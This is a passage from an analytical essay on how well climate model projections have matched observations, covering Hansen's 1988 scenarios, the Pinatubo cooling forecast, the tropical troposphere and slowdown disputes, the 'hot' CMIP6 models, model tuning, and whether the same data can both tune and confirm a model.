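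The overshoot has since shrunk. By 2025, Scenario B's trend was about 26% above the observed trend, though some of the recent rapid warming may come from internal variability.

### A forecast of cooling

Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and put millions of tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze of reflective droplets. Before the eruption, Hansen and two colleagues had expected rapid warming in the early 1990s, as they wrote in *Comparison of Solar and Other Influences on Long-Term Climate*. The haze changed the forcing. Hansen's group used data presented in September 1991 to estimate that its effect would be about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, in Mexico, and put this forcing into the model they had used for the 1988 scenarios.

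In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. They predicted about half a degree of cooling. While the test was still under way, Hansen told the Christian Science Monitor that the eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate the climate.

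*A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (1996), by Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, including Hansen, reported that surface cooling peaked at 0.5 °C between September and November 1992. A separate analysis by Parker, Wilson and colleagues, *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, also found cooling of up to 0.5 °C, but placed it in the middle of 1992. The US Geological Survey's volume on the eruption, *FIRE and MUD*, puts the cooling at perhaps 0.4 °C. Temperatures recovered in 1993, as forecast.

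Some details of the prediction were wrong. The first two northern winters after the eruption were about 0.4 °C warmer than in the model, with the extra warmth over Asia and North America. The stratosphere, which the haze heats, stayed warm longer than predicted because Hansen's group had assumed the droplets would shrink within months. Instead, they grew for about a year. On average, the model also cooled slightly too much.

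This prediction was risky in Popper's sense because it specified a direction, a size and a date, and the direction was opposite to the recent trend. Hansen's group also could not have taken the size from earlier eruptions, because average cooling after the five largest since 1880, including Pinatubo, peaked at only about a quarter of a degree. But we can infer little about climate sensitivity from the prediction's success. Sato and colleagues noted that the response to such a brief forcing depends only weakly on how much the climate would eventually warm or cool under a lasting one.

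### Whether the forcing correction is an excuse

Pielke and other critics complained that defenders explain away every failure. Replacing a projection's assumed forcings with the actual ones after the temperatures are known could be an example of this.

For greenhouse gases it is not. Anyone can measure how much methane and CFC the air contains without using a climate model or temperature records, and there was less than Hansen had assumed. The correction also does not always favour the modellers. It brought Scenario B closer to observations, but it also showed that Mitchell's projection had matched them by luck, and the average skill of the 17 projections was 0.69 both with and without it.

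The case is weaker for aerosols, the small particles from burning fuel that mostly cool the climate. Scientists know their past effect only roughly, so Hausfather and colleagues used a thousand estimates of the total forcing. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, argue that aerosol cooling grew between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate. If they are right, total forcing grew more slowly than Hausfather and colleagues assumed, and the climate warmed more per unit of forcing.

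Estimates of Scenario B's excess forcing have also grown. In 2007, when the projected and observed temperatures still matched well, RealClimate put the excess at 5 to 10%. By 2018, when the projection was clearly too warm, the estimate was 20 to 30%. The periods and definitions differ, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that anyone adjusted the forcing to suit the result. But a sceptic can fairly ask for a correction whose method is fixed before the temperatures are known.

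McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, objected more specifically that a critic may correct the gas concentrations but not the forcing, because converting concentrations into forcing is part of what a climate model does. They are right that correcting the forcing could hide a mistake in that conversion. But in Scenario B the concentrations themselves were wrong, as McKitrick and Christy acknowledged for methane and CFCs.

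They also pointed out that Scenario C, in which greenhouse gases stop rising, had matched the observed trend best, and suggested that these gases might have had very little effect since the 1990s. The data to 2025 weaken that suggestion, because Scenario B, in which the gases keep rising, is now closer to the observed trend. Scenario B is 0.06 °C per decade too high, while Scenario C is 0.08 °C per decade too low.

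Michaels accused Hausfather and colleagues of correcting selectively. In *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, he wrote that Hansen's model had exaggerated the cooling from sulphate aerosols threefold, and that correcting this too would make Scenario B hotter than Scenario A. Correcting only the convenient errors would indeed be cheating. But according to RealClimate's 2007 account, the scenarios contained greenhouse gases and a few volcanic eruptions, and no sulphate from burning fuel, so there appears to have been no such error to correct.

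### How demanding the test was

A projection can also pass because the test is easy. Pielke wrote in 2008 that Hansen's forecast and the first four IPCC reports could not all be right, because they disagreed with one another. Among the 17 projections, the IPCC's 1990 projection was more than a third too warm and its 1995 projection about 30% too cool, yet both count as consistent with observations. The economist Matthew Lilley, quoted in the Bet On It blog post *Epstein Audit I*, argues that Hausfather and colleagues made the uncertainty in the observed trend far too wide, so that even contradictory models pass. The skill scores are less affected by this problem because they measure how far each projection missed.

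In the first of the two main parts of his critique, McKitrick removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño from one of the temperature records, which lowered the 1988–2017 trend from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Scenario B and the IPCC's 1990 projection significantly overshot this lower trend. This correction was also made after the event, but it is reasonable in principle because the eruption of Pinatubo near the start of the period steepened the observed trend. However, McKitrick estimated the volcanic effect without allowing for greenhouse warming at the same time. Temperatures rose after 1992 both because the volcanic haze cleared and because greenhouse gases increased, so his method may have attributed some of the greenhouse warming to the clearing haze.

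His other argument concerns implied TCR. Human-caused forcing is nonstationary, meaning that it keeps drifting upwards and does not return to a fixed level or trend. By McKitrick's tests, temperature fluctuates around a steady trend. Fitting a line between series that differ in this way can make the result look more precise than it is. McKitrick therefore compared the yearly changes in temperature with the yearly changes in forcing. The margins of error became so wide that the observed TCR could have been zero or negative. The models still did not differ significantly from the observations, but McKitrick concluded that the records were too short to test them.

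But his remedy discards most of the evidence. In the invented case above, forcing rises by 0.04 W/m² in a typical year, which should warm the world by 0.02 °C. Year-to-year noise is about 0.1 °C, so a comparison of yearly changes could easily miss the effect even if the model were exactly right. McKitrick admitted that the method makes poor use of any delayed response, and a commenter on his post objected that it treats temperature as a random walk, which makes no physical sense. McKitrick, Vogelsang and Christy (2023) later took the statistical question further in *Temperature Trends, Climate Attribution and the Nonstationarity Question*.

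McKitrick also suspected that the models matched the temperatures because too high a sensitivity made up for natural warming they had left out. He relied partly on a 2018 study by Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry that found a low sensitivity, but Cowtan and Jacobs have challenged that study in print. Lewis added that total forcing since 1970 had grown over 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone, so an early model that used only carbon dioxide and still matched the temperatures must have overstated the warming from a given forcing. Hausfather and colleagues had reported the same weakness in the 1970s models. They do not appear to have published a reply to McKitrick, though he says Hausfather promised to correct some faulty equations in their paper's supplement.

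### Whether a trend line would have done as well

The skill score compares each projection with a forecast of no change. Lilley acknowledges that the models consistently beat that forecast by a decent margin. A forecast that extends the recent temperature trend in a straight line is harder to beat.

Extending the past temperature trend would have been less accurate than the climate projections of the early 1970s. Global temperatures had been flat or falling for decades, so extending the trend would have meant forecasting no warming or slight cooling. In 1972 John Sawyer, of the British Met Office, projected 0.6 °C of warming by 2000, and about 0.5 °C followed.

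The straight-line forecast does much better against later projections. The world warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade for much of the period after 1970, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. A line drawn from 1970 in the late 1980s could well have beaten Scenario B, but a forecaster in 1988 would have needed a reason not to start it in 1940, which would have made it flatter. By 2001 the choice of starting date was easier. The IPCC's projection that year, 0.17 °C per decade, was very accurate, but so was the line, so a good match since 2001 is weak evidence that the models add anything to the trend.

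But extending a trend line cannot predict what happens when the forcing changes. In September 1991, a trend line would have predicted more warming, while Hansen's model predicted half a degree of cooling. Governments want projections that account for such changes so they can compare the effects of rising and falling emissions.

### Rainfall, regions and much higher warming

Hausfather and colleagues tested only the global average temperature, which early modellers reported most often and which has one of the longest and most accurate records. RealClimate's 2007 post left out rainfall, tropical atmospheric circulation and the temperature contrast between low and high latitudes. A model can get the global average right despite large regional errors if those errors cancel out. The Pinatubo forecast got the global cooling about right but was wrong about two winters across Asia and North America.

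Models published before 1988 were mostly simple energy-balance calculations, with no winds or storms, yet they projected global warming about as well as the larger models that followed. Accurate projections of global warming therefore cannot confirm the parts of a modern model that produce regional rainfall.

The record also doesn't settle how much warming will eventually follow. It is evidence against very low sensitivities, such as Rasool and Schneider's 0.8 °C, but Nordhaus's projection, with a sensitivity of 2.0 °C, and Hansen's Scenario B, with 4.2 °C, both pass the test on implied TCR. The two could show similar warming for thirty years and then diverge, because Nordhaus's model warmed immediately while the ocean in Hansen's model slowed its warming.

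The world has warmed by a little over 1 °C since 1970. Implied TCR depends on the assumption that each extra watt brings the same warming as the last, which has held up fairly well over that range. A projection of 3 or 4 °C requires the assumption to keep holding in a climate with less ice and different clouds, and the thermometer record can't be used to test that.

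## Cases in which observations and models disagreed

The old projections of global surface temperature were fairly accurate, so we learn little from them about how climate scientists respond when a model fails. We learn more from three disagreements, which concern the air above the tropics, the slower surface warming from 1998 to 2012, and the newest models, many of which have warmed too fast. In each case, someone attributed the mismatch to something other than the models' physics, and critics called this an excuse.

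### The air above the tropics

Models project that the tropical troposphere will warm more than the surface below it, because warm, moist air rising from the ocean releases heat when its water vapour condenses several kilometres up. Surface warming from any cause should have this effect. Yet some satellite and balloon records showed little or no warming at those heights after 1979.

In a paper published online in December 2007, David Douglass, John Christy, Benjamin Pearson and Fred Singer concluded that the models and the observations disagreed to a statistically significant extent. Singer wrote elsewhere that the result "clearly falsifies the hypothesis of anthropogenic greenhouse warming". The result could not have falsified that hypothesis even if the statistics had been sound. If the surface warms and the air above it does not, either the models are wrong about tropical air or one of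 the records is wrong. Carbon dioxide may still have warmed the surface in either case.

Santer, Thorne and colleagues (2008), in *Consistency of modelled and observed temperature trends in the tropical troposphere*, replied that the statistics used by Douglass and colleagues were not sound. They repeated the test on 49 simulations from 19 models, covering 1979 to 1999. The models' average trend in the lower troposphere was 0.215 °C per decade, compared with 0.060 °C in the satellite record from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), which Christy helps to produce. Douglass and colleagues divided such gaps by the uncertainty of the models' average, which was about 0.02 °C per decade because averaging over 19 models removes most of the noise. This makes the UAH gap look very large, at more than seven times the uncertainty.

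But the real climate is like a single throw of Schmidt and Rahmstorf's dice, and need not land close to the average of many. Santer and colleagues illustrated the point with five runs of one Japanese model. The physics and the forcings were identical, yet the trends ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 °C per decade, largely because El Niños came at different times. Their corrected test was

d = (average model trend − observed trend) / √(s²/n + SE²),

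where s is the spread of trends among the models, n is the number of models, and SE is the standard error of the observed trend. Douglass and colleagues had left out SE. Values of d above about 2 count as a significant disagreement.

| Quantity compared | Satellite record | Douglass test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower troposphere | RSS | 2.25 | 0.37 |
| Lower troposphere | UAH | 7.16 | 1.11 |
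| Surface minus lower troposphere | RSS | 0.49 to 3.05 | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| Surface minus lower troposphere | UAH | 11.43 to 17.05 | 2.68 to 3.52 |

RSS is Remote Sensing Systems, a Californian company that analyses the same satellite measurements. The ranges in the lower rows come from using four different surface records.

Santer and colleagues also tried both tests on artificial series generated by the same random process, so any difference between the series was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. The Douglass test found one 65% of the time with 19 series and 84% of the time with 100. The corrected test stayed within two percentage points of the expected rate.

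So the original claim of falsification fails. But the corrected test on the lower troposphere is very easy to pass. The standard error of the UAH trend was 0.138 °C per decade, so the same observations would have been consistent with no warming or with warming of 0.3 °C per decade. Comparing the surface with the troposphere is a more demanding test, because El Niño affects both and subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise. In that test the models agreed with RSS but not with UAH, whichever surface record Santer and colleagues used. Their conclusion that no serious discrepancy remained therefore depended on RSS being the better record.

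The comparison also stopped in 1999, when most of the simulations ended, although the satellite data ran to 2007. McKitrick and two colleagues repeated the comparison in 2010 with data up to 2009. They found that the tropical troposphere warmed two to four times as fast in the models as in the observations, and that the difference was statistically significant.

### Whether to take the data at face value

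The satellites measure microwaves that oxygen molecules emit. Analysts convert these measurements into temperatures, correcting for orbits that sink and drift and for differences between the instruments on successive satellites. According to Santer and colleagues, choices made in this processing could change the tropical trend in the lower troposphere by at least 0.10 °C per decade, which is more than the UAH trend itself.

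Balloon records have similar problems because stations moved and changed their instruments. The University of Vienna had issued three versions of its balloon record. The first showed little warming of the tropical troposphere, while the other two showed more than 0.6 °C per decade at about 12 km. Douglass and colleagues had access to all three and presented only the first.

*The Role of “Complex” Empiricism in the Debates About Satellite Data* (Lloyd 2012) treats the dispute as a clash between two philosophies. A direct empiricist derives a prediction from a model, compares it with the data, and rejects the model if they differ. A complex empiricist holds that the data also depend partly on assumptions, and evaluates those assumptions along with the model. In an earlier abstract, *The debates about satellite MSU data and climate models*, Lloyd noted that Christy and his collaborator Roy Spencer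 often cited balloon data as independent confirmation of their satellite record. That confirmation depends on the balloon data being reliable, and other analysts did not accept them as a foundation.

Complex empiricism better describes how scientists derive temperatures from microwave readings. It is also dangerous, because it gives a model's defenders a standing reason to doubt any record that contradicts the model. Correcting a record therefore requires a reason that would hold even if the model were wrong.

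Several of the satellite corrections had a justification that didn't depend on climate models. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel pointed out that drag was slowly lowering the satellites, which made the air beneath them seem to cool. Anyone can check a satellite's height without a climate model. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found that Christy and Spencer had adjusted incorrectly for changes in the time of day when the satellites passed over the tropics, and Christy and Spencer accepted the correction. According to a post on easterbrook.ca, a computer scientist's blog, a series of corrections gradually turned an apparent cooling into a warming. The RSS trend later rose from 0.130 to 0.166 °C per decade when RSS let the adjustment between satellites vary with latitude. Christy's own group had done this since 2003, so RSS is very unlikely to have adopted the method to make its data agree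 with the models.

A sceptic can still object that researchers searched harder for errors when the data disagreed with the models than when the two agreed. That is probably true, and errors that brought the data closer to the models may have gone unnoticed as a result, but the errors that researchers did find were still real.

The corrections did not close the gap. In 2021 RealClimate conceded that observed trends in the middle troposphere were "very much on the low side" of model projections, although surface trends were much closer. Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues reported in 2022 that the tropical middle troposphere had warmed about twice as fast in models as in satellite records since 1979. They estimated that internal variability had reduced the real warming by 0.07 ± 0.07 °C per decade between 1979 and 2014. They also found that the forcing data contained an artificial jump in how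 much the smoke from burning vegetation varied from year to year, which added 0.04 °C per decade to the trend in one model.

The smoke explanation is easy to check, because a modeller can smooth out the jump and run the model again. The estimate of internal variability is less secure, because Po-Chedley and colleagues obtained it with a statistical method trained on climate models. The comparisons that RealClimate updated in January 2026 still include the tropical troposphere, and the dispute continues. On the evidence so far, many models warm the tropical troposphere too fast, and nobody has fully explained the excess warming.

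### The slowdown of 1998–2012

Between 1998 and 2012 the Earth's surface warmed much more slowly than the models had projected. The IPCC's 2013 report compared the record with 114 runs of CMIP5 models and found that 111 of them showed faster warming. Schmidt and Rahmstorf had said that about 15 years of data would make a meaningful test, so by the defenders' own standard this mismatch needed an explanation.

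Part of the disagreement came from the choice of years. Mann, Steinman and colleagues (2026), in *2024 global temperature record is consistent with model-predicted warming*, estimate that temperatures as high as those of 1998 had about a 2.5% chance of occurring that year, even with human-caused warming. A trend that starts in such a warm year will be low. Calculations of how long a trend has to be usually assume that nobody picked the starting year after seeing the data.

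Climate scientists proposed several other causes, some easier to check than others. One was a fault in the measurements. Over these years buoys replaced many of the ships that measured sea temperature, and buoys give slightly cooler readings because a ship's engine room warms the water before the crew measures it. In 2015 the US agency NOAA corrected for this, which roughly doubled the warming trend in its data for 1998 to 2012. Critics accused NOAA of adjusting the data to remove the slowdown. Hausfather and colleagues then built separate records from buoys alone, satellites alone and floats that drift below the surface, so that none mixed ships with buoys. All of these records matched the corrected NOAA record better than the old one.

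Another cause was that the CMIP5 modellers used observed forcings only up to 2005. The scenario they used after that did not include some small volcanic eruptions or an unusually quiet sun. RealClimate estimates that updating the forcings lowers the projected temperature for 2022 by about 0.1 °C. Using water temperature over the oceans, as temperature records do, lowers it by about another 0.05 °C, because modellers usually report air temperature, which warms slightly faster.

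The remaining candidate explanation for the slowdown was the Pacific. In 2013, Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie made the sea surface temperatures in a climate model follow observations in the eastern tropical Pacific, about 8% of the globe. The rest of the model was free to respond, and its global warming slowed much as it had in reality. This showed that a cool Pacific was enough to produce the slowdown, but not why the Pacific was cool. If internal variability was responsible, the cooling would end and faster warming would return, but if the models responded wrongly to greenhouse gases, the cooling might persist.

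According to Skeptical Science, the slowdown largely vanished in the years that followed. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, reports that 2025 was about 1.44 °C warmer than pre-industrial times and among the three warmest years on record. By 2017, Iselin Medhaug and colleagues had reconciled the models with the data by accounting for changes in forcing, ocean heat uptake, natural variability and gaps in the coverage of the record. They traced much of the apparent contradiction between earlier studies to different datasets and definitions of the slowdown.

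A combination of small causes is not very convincing by itself, because anyone with enough causes to choose from can explain almost any gap. The case for this combination depends on checks of the individual causes. The ocean measurements passed a direct check, and the return of the warming was consistent with the Pacific explanation, though defenders had to wait several years for it.

### Hot models and recent heat

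In a December 2025 comparison republished by Skeptical Science, Hausfather found that the CMIP6 models, run around 2020, had on average warmed about 25% faster than observations since 1970. CMIP5, the previous generation, was about 10% too fast, and CMIP3, the generation before that, was almost exactly right. The excess in CMIP6 comes from a group of "hot models" with a climate sensitivity above 5 °C.

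The IPCC's 2021 report did not rely on the unadjusted CMIP6 average. In 2022, Hausfather and colleagues suggested dropping any model with a transient climate response (TCR) outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. The remaining models match the warming since 1970, but this is weak evidence for them because the IPCC had derived the TCR range partly from the observed warming.

From 2011 to 2025 the world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade. For trends that start in the early 2000s, the observed warming is faster than in nearly all the CMIP3 runs, and over the past 18 years it has also been faster than in nearly all the CMIP5 runs. The gap between the observations and CMIP5 is now larger than at the end of the slowdown, and in the opposite direction.

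Hausfather suspects internal variability here too, because the period began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, and 2024 had an El Niño. He puts the human-caused rate at about 0.27 °C per decade, which would be consistent with the screened models, but thinks it is too early to say whether the hot models were right. Defenders are at least applying the same explanation in both directions, since they used it in 2012 to argue that the models were not too hot, and some of them now use it to argue that the older models were not too cool.

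Climate scientists disagree about how unusual the recent heat was. In 2024, Schmidt and Hausfather published a *New York Times* essay titled "We Study Climate Change. We Can't Explain What We're Seeing." Both had defended the record of past projections, so the title suggests that they were not determined to explain away every failure. Jens Terhaar and colleagues estimated that the jump in sea surface temperature in 2023 and 2024 was a one-in-512-year event, "unlikely but not unexpected".

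Mann and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion. They took the average of the CMIP6 models as the expected warming, fitted a statistical model to the departures from it between 1880 and 2022, and generated 40,000 artificial temperature histories. About 12% of these were at least as warm in 2024 as the real world, which makes that year's warmth roughly a one-in-eight-year event. The figure ranged from 4 to 19% depending on the temperature record and the set of models, and dropping the hot models made little difference. Without human-caused warming, none of the 40,000 histories reached the observed temperature. Mann and colleagues also criticised Terhaar and colleagues for separating natural variability from the warming trend in a way that confuses the two.

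The estimates differ partly because the two groups asked different questions. Terhaar and colleagues asked how unusual the jump in temperature was, while Mann and colleagues asked how unusual the resulting temperature was, given the warming the models led them to expect by then. A large jump can end at an ordinary temperature if it starts from a cool year.

The calmer result can show that 2024 was no great surprise after the warming up to 2022, but it cannot show that the models have the right sensitivity. Mann and colleagues first multiplied the models' average by whatever factor fitted the observations best. The factors were close to 1, between 0.94 and 1.12, but the method would have scaled down a model average that warmed much too fast, which could then have passed. The chance of one warm year also doesn't settle whether warming has sped up. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has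 nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* describes an analysis that found rates of 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade since 2013 or 2014, compared with about 0.2 before.

### Whether the discarded models were right

In August 2026 several outlets reported that the hot models, those with high climate sensitivity, had been right all along. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, wrote that the models behind the official projections were "all wrong". The study behind these reports, *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded more cautiously that it was becoming increasingly difficult to exclude the high-sensitivity models entirely.

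Earlier researchers had noticed that models which warmed more in the recent past also have a higher transient climate response (TCR). They fitted a line to this relationship, used it to estimate the TCR from observed warming, and concluded that the hottest models were implausible. Many of them used the years 1981 to 2014, which include the slowdown. Gyuleva and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate, from each year's map of surface temperatures, how much internal variability had raised or lowered the global average. They found that it had reduced the warming trend over those years by 0.026 °C per decade. Allowing for this raises the estimated TCR by 0.21 °C, and extending the data to 2024 brings the total increase to about 0.3 °C.

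Eric Worrall took this for an evasion. His post *Claim* (2026), on Watts Up With That, a blog that opposes mainstream climate science, had "natural variability" in quotation marks in its headline, and in the summary he asked whether the answer to a disagreement was to "claim the model is right anyway". Judging by the temperatures alone, his suspicion is reasonable. Gyuleva and colleagues trained their filter on climate models, and they acknowledge that it would treat a cool Pacific the same way whether chance or greenhouse gases had caused it. If greenhouse gases had, the models would be wrong about the Pacific, and the filter would hide the error.

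Besides the filter, Gyuleva and colleagues used satellite measurements, available since 2001, of how much sunlight the Earth reflects and how much heat it radiates to space. Models show broadly similar trends in the difference between incoming and outgoing energy, perhaps because modellers tune it, but they differ in how the trend divides between sunlight and heat. In models that warm quickly, the planet absorbs more sunlight as clouds and ice shrink, and radiates more heat as its surface warms. The satellite measurements show a split like that in the faster-warming models. As far as the researchers know, no modelling centre systematically tunes its model to this split, so it is a fairly independent test. It gives a TCR of 1.8 to 3.0 °C.

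They combined the two kinds of evidence into a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C. With or without the filter, no model matched both the observed temperature trend since 1981 and the observed radiation trend since 2001. When they used the years since 2001 for both trends, a single family of models matched. Nearly all the models, including most of the hot ones, therefore failed one of the two tests, so "right all along" describes them poorly. Gyuleva told Aris that the result needs confirmation from other sources. The climate scientist Drew Shindell welcomed the filtering but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good yardstick.

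The study also implies that the IPCC was too quick to discount some models and that the official projections are too low, whereas an evasion would defend those projections.

### Finding the faulty part

In 2010, Lenhard and Winsberg doubted that modellers can usually trace an error to one component. To see why, suppose a formula makes clouds reflect too much sunlight, and modellers have unknowingly compensated by making the sea ice too dark. If they replace the cloud formula with a perfect one, the model will become too warm. Its overall fit will get worse even though the cloud formula has improved, so a modeller who judges by overall fit will put the old formula back.

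The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin replied in 2023 with examples of errors that climate scientists had diagnosed, often by reasoning about which physical process could produce a particular pattern of disagreement. O'Loughlin thinks a single model's complexity is a smaller obstacle than comparing dozens of models at once, when nobody knows all of them well. The hot models support both sides. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that most of the increase in sensitivity from CMIP5 to CMIP6 came from clouds outside the tropics, which thin out and reflect less sunlight as the world warms. This identifies the process responsible, but not which of the many formulas that affect clouds should change, or whether the newer models simulate clouds worse than the older ones.

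A repair is legitimate rather than evasive if someone has tested it on evidence other than the mismatch it was meant to remove, and the test could have gone against it. For example, the satellites might not have been sinking, and the buoy-only record might have matched the old ocean temperatures. The test must also cover the size of the effect, because a real but tiny error in a thermometer does not excuse a large error in a model.

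Internal variability is the explanation most open to abuse, because it is always present and can act in either direction. Mann and colleagues mention an unresolved case, the largest recent mismatch in their comparison. After Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the models cooled substantially more than the world did. An El Niño was under way and probably offset some of the cooling. If the El Niño occurred by chance, the mismatch is not due to an error in the models. But some researchers think large tropical eruptions make an El Niño more likely, an effect that most models do not reproduce. If they are right, the mismatch is partly due to an error in the models.

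Anyone can commit now to a test of whether internal variability has inflated the recent warming trend. If it has, warming should fall back towards 0.27 °C per decade over the coming years. If warming stays near 0.4 °C per decade, that explanation will have failed and the older models will have been too cool. The radiation measurements could help settle the matter sooner, but they rely heavily on several satellites that are due to be decommissioned, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

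## What fitting the known past can show

A hindcast is an easier test than a forecast, as Kummer complained, because modellers already know the answer and can adjust the model until it matches. Hausfather and colleagues, who chose to check old projections instead, made the milder point that modellers do not always keep hindcasts separate from tuning. The value of a good hindcast therefore depends on what modellers adjust and which observations they try to match.

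### How modellers tune

A parameterization contains numbers that neither theory nor measurement fixes precisely, such as a factor for how fast ice crystals fall through a cloud. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how modellers choose these numbers. They start with single formulas, move on to the whole atmosphere or ocean, and finish with the complete model. At each stage they look for values that bring the output closer to selected observations.

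The main target modellers share when they tune their models is the planet's energy budget. The sun supplies about 340 W/m², averaged over the globe, and the Earth returns almost all of it to space. An error of 1 W/m² in a model's budget typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m², with an uncertainty of several W/m², so modellers can remove a 1 W/m² error by changing the clouds' effect by only 5%. For example, if they make ice crystals fall faster, the ice clouds thin, and the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat.

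In 2014, Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 said they adjusted parameters in this way. Twentieth-century warming was a very important or decisive target for 35% of the centres, while 30% would not consider it at all during development. Even modellers who avoid tuning to the warming may do so by accident. They might leave a parameter alone because the warming already looks right, or replace a cloud formula because the model's sensitivity seems too high. Outsiders could seldom tell how a model had been tuned, because CMIP5 did not require centres to describe their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that some modellers kept quiet about it for fear of helping critics of climate projections.

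### Different models, same warming

One of those critics, Curry (2016), asked in *The art and science of climate model tuning* how every model could accurately reproduce twentieth-century warming when their climate sensitivities differ by a factor of two. Part of the answer is that not every model does. RealClimate pointed out that warming from 1900 to 1999 in CMIP5 simulations ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, which is far too wide a range if every modelling group had tuned precisely to the record.

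The rest of the answer is that errors can compensate. Hourdin and colleagues use an approximation for warming under a gradually rising forcing, which amounts to

warming so far ≈ F / (λ + κ),

where F is the forcing, λ is again the heat lost to space per degree of warming, and κ is the heat the deep ocean takes up per degree. Take two invented models, both with κ = 0.8. The less sensitive one has λ = 1.7 and a forcing to date of 2.0 W/m², so it has warmed by 0.8 °C. The more sensitive one has λ = 0.7, but its aerosols cancel more of the greenhouse effect, leaving a forcing of 1.2 W/m². It has also warmed by 0.8 °C. Now let the air become cleaner and greenhouse gases accumulate until the forcing is 5 W/m² in both. The first warms by 2.0 °C and the second by 3.3 °C.

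In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found this pattern in a set of real models, where those with high sensitivity tended to have a smaller total forcing. The pattern was less clear in the later CMIP5 models. It may have come from deliberate tuning or from many small choices not intended as tuning, but either way a match with the total warming is weak evidence about sensitivity.

### A model tuned to the warming record

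Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match With Instrumental*, describe a case in which modellers openly tuned a model to past warming. In 2013 their group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg corrected several programming errors in its atmosphere model and found that the model's climate sensitivity had doubled to about 7 °C. Low clouds over the tropics, which reflect sunlight, now disappeared quickly as the model warmed. The previous version had warmed more than the real world in the twentieth century, so the new one was bound to warm too much. The modellers did not want to put the errors back and had no plans to add aerosol effects that could have offset the warming, so they decided to bring the sensitivity down to about 3 °C.

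A full measurement of sensitivity takes weeks or months of computing, so the modellers used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated ten years of the atmosphere alone, with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, and calculated the feedback parameter λ from the change in the energy budget. λ was half its old value, which meant that sensitivity had roughly doubled.

The most effective adjustment was to make the rising air in shallow clouds mix more with its surroundings, which made the cloud cover shrink less with warming. But the sensitivity rose back to nearly 5 °C during later development, and when the modellers lowered it again, the sea ice became too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land. After further compromises, they reached a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C. The average of 100 simulations with the finished atmosphere model follows the observed long-term warming very well.

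RealClimate had commented in 2016 that tuning this model to avoid a sensitivity of 7 °C was probably justified, given the evidence against so high a value, but that tuning it to a specific value was not. Mauritsen and Roeckner answer that they aimed to match the warming and changed the sensitivity only as a means to that end. That is a fair account of their motives, but it also means that they tuned the model to produce the close match.

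Mauritsen and Roeckner also checked whether strong aerosol cooling could have hidden the high sensitivity. In a simple two-layer model, a sensitivity of 7 °C produced about 0.5 °C too much warming. Raising the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² brought the total warming back to the observed value, but made the years from the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then changed little, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. The timing of the warming therefore limits how far an error in aerosol cooling can offset an error in sensitivity, so the full record is a better test than the total warming alone. They still regard a reasonable match to the record as necessary but insufficient for trusting a projection.

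### Whether the same data can tune and confirm

The IPCC's 2007 report stated the common rule that if modellers have tuned a model to match an observed quantity, the match cannot build confidence in the model. The reasoning is that a bad model would also have matched after enough tuning. The hydrologists whom Oreskes and colleagues criticised in 1994 broke this rule whenever they retuned a model to the data they had set aside for testing it.

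The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that the rule does not follow from the logic of evidence, at least on a Bayesian account. An invented example shows why. Models A and B each have one uncertain number with ten possible settings, all equally likely before anyone consults the temperature record. Model A fits the record under six of its settings, and model B under one. Modellers tune both and publish a version of each that fits.

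The published versions of A and B fit the record equally well. But suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the record is certain under any setting that fits and impossible under the others. The probability of the record is then 6/10 if A is right and 1/10 if B is right. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, A is now six times as likely as B. The record also rules out four of A's settings and nine of B's, which is what tuning does, so a single use of the data both tunes the models and supports A over B.

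The general formula is

P(E | A) = P(E | A₁) × P(A₁ | A) + P(E | A₂) × P(A₂ | A) + …,

where E is the evidence and A₁, A₂ and so on are the versions of A with different settings. A model can therefore gain support because more of its settings fit, or because the settings that fit were more plausible to begin with. If A and B each fit under a single setting, but physicists had given A's setting a probability of 30% and B's only 5%, the odds would again be 6 to 1.

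Steele and Werndl find similar reasoning in a 2002 study by Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann, which compared models driven by both natural and human forcings with models driven by human forcings alone. The study used the same past temperatures to estimate the aerosol forcing and to judge which group did better. All the best-fitting versions included natural forcings. Steele and Werndl think this comparison was sound, but under the rule in the IPCC report it would be worthless because the data had already been used for tuning.

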